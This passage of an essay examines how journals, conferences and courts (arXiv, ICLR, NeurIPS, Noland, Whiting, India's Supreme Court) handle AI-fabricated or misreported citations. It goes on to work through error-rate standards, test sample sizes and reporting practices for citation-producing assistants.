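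arXiv's list of faults includes "incorrect references" and "misleading content", so on paper the policy also covers misreporting. In practice the standard of proof rules most of it out. People misread real papers without any help from AI, so a misreported source is almost never incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output. The suspension also depends on AI being involved, and arXiv would have to use its general standards against an author who invented a source by hand.

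James Miller asked whether every coauthor must check every citation. arXiv typically holds all coauthors jointly responsible if they agreed to the submission. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to find and punish the member who posted the paper, though it may also suspend that person.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the policy. By Zhao and colleagues' estimate, thousands of manuscripts a year would qualify. Staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. Richardson told Times Higher Education that if arXiv pursues only a few of them, other authors will have little reason to change their habits.

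### Conferences and publishers

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference unrelated to the law reporters with the same initials, forbids false or misleading claims whether or not the author used a language model. To enforce this rule in submissions, the organizers mainly looked for references that did not exist or had "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", so a badly garbled reference to a real paper could also count as a violation.

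A program checked the references against several databases and the web, but it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4.0%) for violations of all kinds, so the share rejected for hallucinated references was lower. Human review would be needed even if false alarms were rare. If each of the 19,525 submissions had 40 references and the program wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, people would have had to clear about 3,900 real references.

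ACL's rule also requires citations to be relevant, but the program chairs rejected 100 or more already accepted papers, all of which cited nonexistent work. The association later required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process, so they lost their place at the 2026 conference but could still be published.

NeurIPS has the broadest rule as written, although its board made a lenient statement about the 2025 papers. It reserves the right to revoke a paper, even after the conference, if, for example, the authors used references from a language model without checking their "correctness, existence and appropriateness" in context. Checking appropriateness is close to checking whether the source supports the claim. But the example covers only model-generated references, so it would not apply to an author who misread a real paper without using a model.

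Publishers have also retracted work over invented references. Tay mentions a Springer Nature book on machine learning that the publisher withdrew because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. These cases are too extreme to show what a publisher would do about one invented reference in 40.

### American courts

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were made up. The lawyer had used ChatGPT and other AI tools to improve the briefs, and the tools amplified each other's fabrications, according to Daily Journal's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The court refused to award money to the opposing side, which had missed the fabrications. It also stated a rule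 that other courts have since adopted: no filing should contain a citation, "whether provided by generative AI or any other source", that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

This rule covers much more than whether a cited case exists. According to The Akron Legal News, the judges also complained of citations that "do not support the propositions for which they are cited". A lawyer who confirmed in a database that every case existed but read none of them would still break the rule.

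In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Noland* and found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* under a volume and page number from another circuit. *Jones* is a real case, but the brief used it to claim that people without lawyers were exempt from a law on sanctions, when the court in *Jones* had upheld sanctions under that law. The brief also attributed three quotations to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Fox v. Vice*, but none of them appear in that opinion.

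The Sixth Circuit asked two lawyers whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. The lawyers refused to answer and called the order void. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not find that AI was responsible, and did not need to. The court excluded typing mistakes and sloppy citations from its count, which would otherwise have been far higher.

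Whether a court can punish an honest mistake depends on the legal power it uses. Under the federal rule on frivolous appeals, judges can make a lawyer pay the other side's fees and up to double its costs even if the lawyer did not mean to mislead anyone. The Sixth Circuit had to use its inherent authority to impose fines as well, and using that authority requires bad faith or something equivalent. The judges inferred bad faith partly from the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves.

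Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, while the two in *Mata* had to pay $5,000 between them. The city's legal fees brought the total to six figures, according to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. The court explained that the misconduct covered three appeals and that smaller fines had plainly not worked. Both men had earlier sanctions for lack of candor, so their case is a poor guide to what a first offender would pay. An Oregon appellate court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 for a single brief, according to Law360's *Ore. Atty Sanctioned $10K For Brief With Fabricated Citations*.

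*Whiting* and *Noland* together give opponents a financial reason to check citations. In *Whiting*, the city used a footnote in its brief to question the citations. This prompted the court's inquiry, and the city recovered its fees in full.

### India and England

The strictest rule comes from the Supreme Court of India's decision of July 2, 2026, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*. A company law tribunal had relied on six precedents in an insolvency case. Three did not exist. The other three were real judgments, one cited under the wrong name, but the tribunal had attributed paragraphs to them that they did not contain. The bank said its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated all six without noticing the errors.

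The Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the case back without ruling on the debt. It declared that a decision is void if it contains even "an iota" of hallucinated material, whether or not that affected the result. An advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct, and a judge who relies on them is guilty of a serious lapse. The court also told the Bar Council of India to draw up guidance and disciplinary measures.

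The ruling covers invented passages in real judgments, which Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* considers more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to detect. It is limited to material that AI made up and doesn't cover an advocate who reads a real judgment and misstates what it decided.

English judges have paid more attention to intent and effect. They let stand the prosecutor's decision that cited *R v J* because its legal principles seemed right. The Supreme Court of India also summarizes *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 English case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had invented. When the judge asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the program had also generated. The judge publicly criticized the firm but did not start contempt proceedings, because he saw no deliberate dishonesty.

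The Indian judgment also quotes a condition that applies to an AI tool rather than its user. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved Garfield Law, a firm built around an AI system for recovering debts. The regulator noted that the system cannot propose case law, which it called a high-risk area for language models. This restriction avoids the question of what error rate would be acceptable.

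| Rule | Does it cover misreporting of real sources? | Does it treat human error the same way? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | On paper, but hard to prove | No | One-year suspension |
| ICLR | Yes, but enforcement focused on references | Yes for false claims | Rejection |
| ACL | Authors must confirm relevance, but the rejections were for nonexistence | Yes | Rejection, with resubmission allowed |
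| NeurIPS | Yes, for references from a model | Not in the example given | Loss of publication status |
| *Noland* | Yes | Yes | $10,000 |
| *Whiting* | Yes, if clear | Yes | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs |
| Supreme Court of India | Only invented passages | No | Decision set aside; misconduct for advocates |

### The error that most scholarly rules miss

Even perfect enforcement against nonexistent references would leave the most common serious human error alone. Take a paper with 40 references, each quoted 1.56 times on average, as in the medical surveys. At human rates, it would contain

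40 × 1.56 × 0.08 ≈ 5 major quotation errors and 40 / 4,000 = 0.01 nonexistent references.

A conference that caught every nonexistent reference in 100 such papers would remove one error and leave about 500. At the current rate of nonexistent references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, it would remove about 11. The rule is worth having, but an assistant could satisfy it and still misreport sources more often than people do.

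### Limits by type of error

The parity view takes its limits from the human rates. The near-zero view concerns only nonexistent references, but its reasoning extends to any error a program can detect without understanding the source. The table's last column lists the check the third view would rely on.

| Error | Parity | Near-zero tolerance, extended to mechanical checks | Checked document |
|---|---|---|---|
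| Nonexistent reference | 1 in 4,000 | None | Look up every reference |
| Wrong bibliographic details | 38% of references | Only errors already in the index | Copy details from the database record |
| Retracted work without a warning | 95% of citations of retracted work | None listed on the day of the check | Repeat the lookup before submission |
| Misquote | No human rate | None where the text is available | Search the source for the quoted words |
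| Major quotation error | 8.0% of quotations | No mechanical limit | Read the sources |
| Minor quotation error | 7.8% of quotations | No mechanical limit | Read the sources |

Parity gives absurd results in the second and third rows. It would let an assistant make errors in more than a third of its references and leave nearly every retraction unmentioned.

Tay explains how a search tool can avoid inventing references. The tool labels each paper it retrieves, and the model cites papers only by label. A script rejects any label not in the retrieved set, and ordinary code writes out the reference from the database record, so the model never composes one. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found none invented, though 14 had small errors such as a wrong year. The design works only if the index contains no fake papers.

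Whether a source supports a claim is a matter of judgment, so the human error rate is a more reasonable standard there. Baethge and Jergas estimate it at 8.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 10.0%. If anything, this standard is slightly strict, because the rate was 10.5% in studies where the number of quotations didn't have to be estimated, and adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished raises the overall figure to 9.8%. Minor errors have a similar average rate, but raters agree on them too rarely for that rate to serve as a pass mark.

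The third view can tolerate a much worse draft. If a checker finds 60% of the major errors and a person corrects all of those, the finished document will match the human rate as long as the draft's error rate is no more than

0.08 / (1 − 0.60) = 20%.

A developer who relies on this calculation has to show that users do the checking, because a user who skips it gets a document with two and a half times the human error rate.

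### How large a test has to be

Finding no invented references in a small test proves little. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent references is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A test of 300 references that finds no invented ones therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still be 40 times the human rate. It takes 3,000 references to show a rate below 0.1%, and 12,000 to match the human rate of one in 4,000. If the testers find one invented reference, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so they need over 50% more references. Tay's 100 references show only that the rate is below about 3%, and the design of the tools is better evidence than the test.

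Major quotation errors are more common, so smaller tests are informative. Suppose raters find 12 in 300 quotations, or 4.0%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 6.9%,

where *p* = 0.04, *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96. That is below the human estimate of 8.0% but above 6.4%, the lower end of the human interval. The developer could say that the assistant probably beats the average medical author, but could not rule out a tie if the true human rate is near the bottom of its range. Ten errors in 300 would give an upper limit of 6.0% and settle the matter, as would 20 in 500, with a limit of 6.1%.

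These figures assume that errors are independent. If each report contributes *m* quotations and errors within a report have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent quotations. With 20 quotations per report and a correlation of 0.05, the 300 quotations count as about 154, and the upper limit rises from 6.9% to 8.4%. The assistant would no longer clearly beat even the 8.0% estimate. Testers should therefore take a few quotations from many reports instead of grading a few reports in full.

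### What developers should report

A published error rate is of little use without its denominator. Developers should give the share of quotations that the cited source doesn't support, the share of references that don't exist, and the share of reports with at least one error. They should also say how many requests the assistant declined.

Developers should report each result with the model version and the retrieval setting: whether search was on, how many searches the model could run, and whether it could read full papers or only abstracts. If raters could not obtain a source, developers should list the citation as unchecked instead of counting it as correct.

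Two raters should grade each quotation independently, without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote it, and the developer should publish how closely the raters agreed. The developer should also report major errors, minor errors, secondary quotations and misquotes separately. A useful report might read: "With web search on, two raters found 12 major errors in 300 quotations from 100 reports, and could not obtain the source for another 21." Readers could compare that result with the error rates in the medical surveys or, better, with those of people doing the same task.

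### Does parity entrench bad practice?

Medical authors have misreported sources at about the same rate since the 1980s, and a standard based on their record could make that rate permanent. If the standard were 8%, a developer who met it would have no reason to reduce errors further, and users might take a passing result as proof that the citations are sound.

The objection is right about where the standard should end up, but it is a weaker reason to reject a tool today. If an assistant misreports 4% of its sources and its users would otherwise misreport 8%, rejecting the assistant until it reaches 1% leaves the error rate at 8%. Except for errors that a program can already remove, the human rate makes sense as the initial limit on an assistant's errors, to be lowered each time better assistants show what is possible.

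### Is zero tolerance unattainable, or unfair to honest authors?

No finite test can prove that an assistant never invents references. But a developer can ensure that every reference comes from a database record and that the assistant shows "not found" when there isn't one. Any invented reference that still appears is then a defect to trace and fix.

Fairness to authors is a separate matter, because a strict limit for the tool does not require a harsh penalty for its user. Even Jessica, who takes a hard line, counts a reference as hallucinated only if an average reader could not identify the intended paper in a reasonable time. The Sixth Circuit similarly excluded typing mistakes. Jessica also thinks it hardly matters whether NeurIPS allows corrections to the 2025 papers, as long as it makes clear that it will not tolerate such references in future.

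A commenter on Jessica's post suggests that authors ask the model for a list of proposed changes and enter them one at a time, instead of accepting a rewritten version. The aim is to avoid slips like that of the friend whose model added a paper while fixing the formatting. An assistant could work this way by default, which would protect honest authors better than a lenient rule.

### Equal rates at a larger scale

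An assistant that errs exactly as often as a person can still do more damage, because it produces more. The total number of errors is

documents × citations per document × error rate.

If AI doubles the number of documents and each contains 50% more citations, the number of errors triples unless the error rate falls. To keep the total constant, a major-error rate of 8% would have to fall to about 2.7%. These multipliers are hypothetical, but both quantities are rising. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about twice its monthly level in 2020, though AI is only one possible cause. Newer versions of ChatGPT put more citations in each legal document, and Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, much as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

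But the number of correct citations triples too. Someone who reads a single paper faces the same risk as before, and people who could never afford a lawyer may now be able to make their case. For these readers and litigants, the error rate matters more than the total number of errors.

The reply fails for anyone who has to check everything that arrives. Suppose a law clerk can check 100 citations a week and catches every error among them. If 100 arrive and 8 are wrong, none of the errors gets through. If 300 arrive at the same error rate, 24 are wrong, and the clerk finds about 8, so about 16 reach the judge. American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, so they have little time for extra checking.

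Lowering the error rate to 2.7% would bring the number of errors back to 8, but the clerk could still check only a third of the citations, so about 5 errors would get through. Making each check faster would help more. If an assistant supplied a link to each source and the exact passage it relied on, and this cut the time per check by two-thirds, the clerk could check all 300 again.
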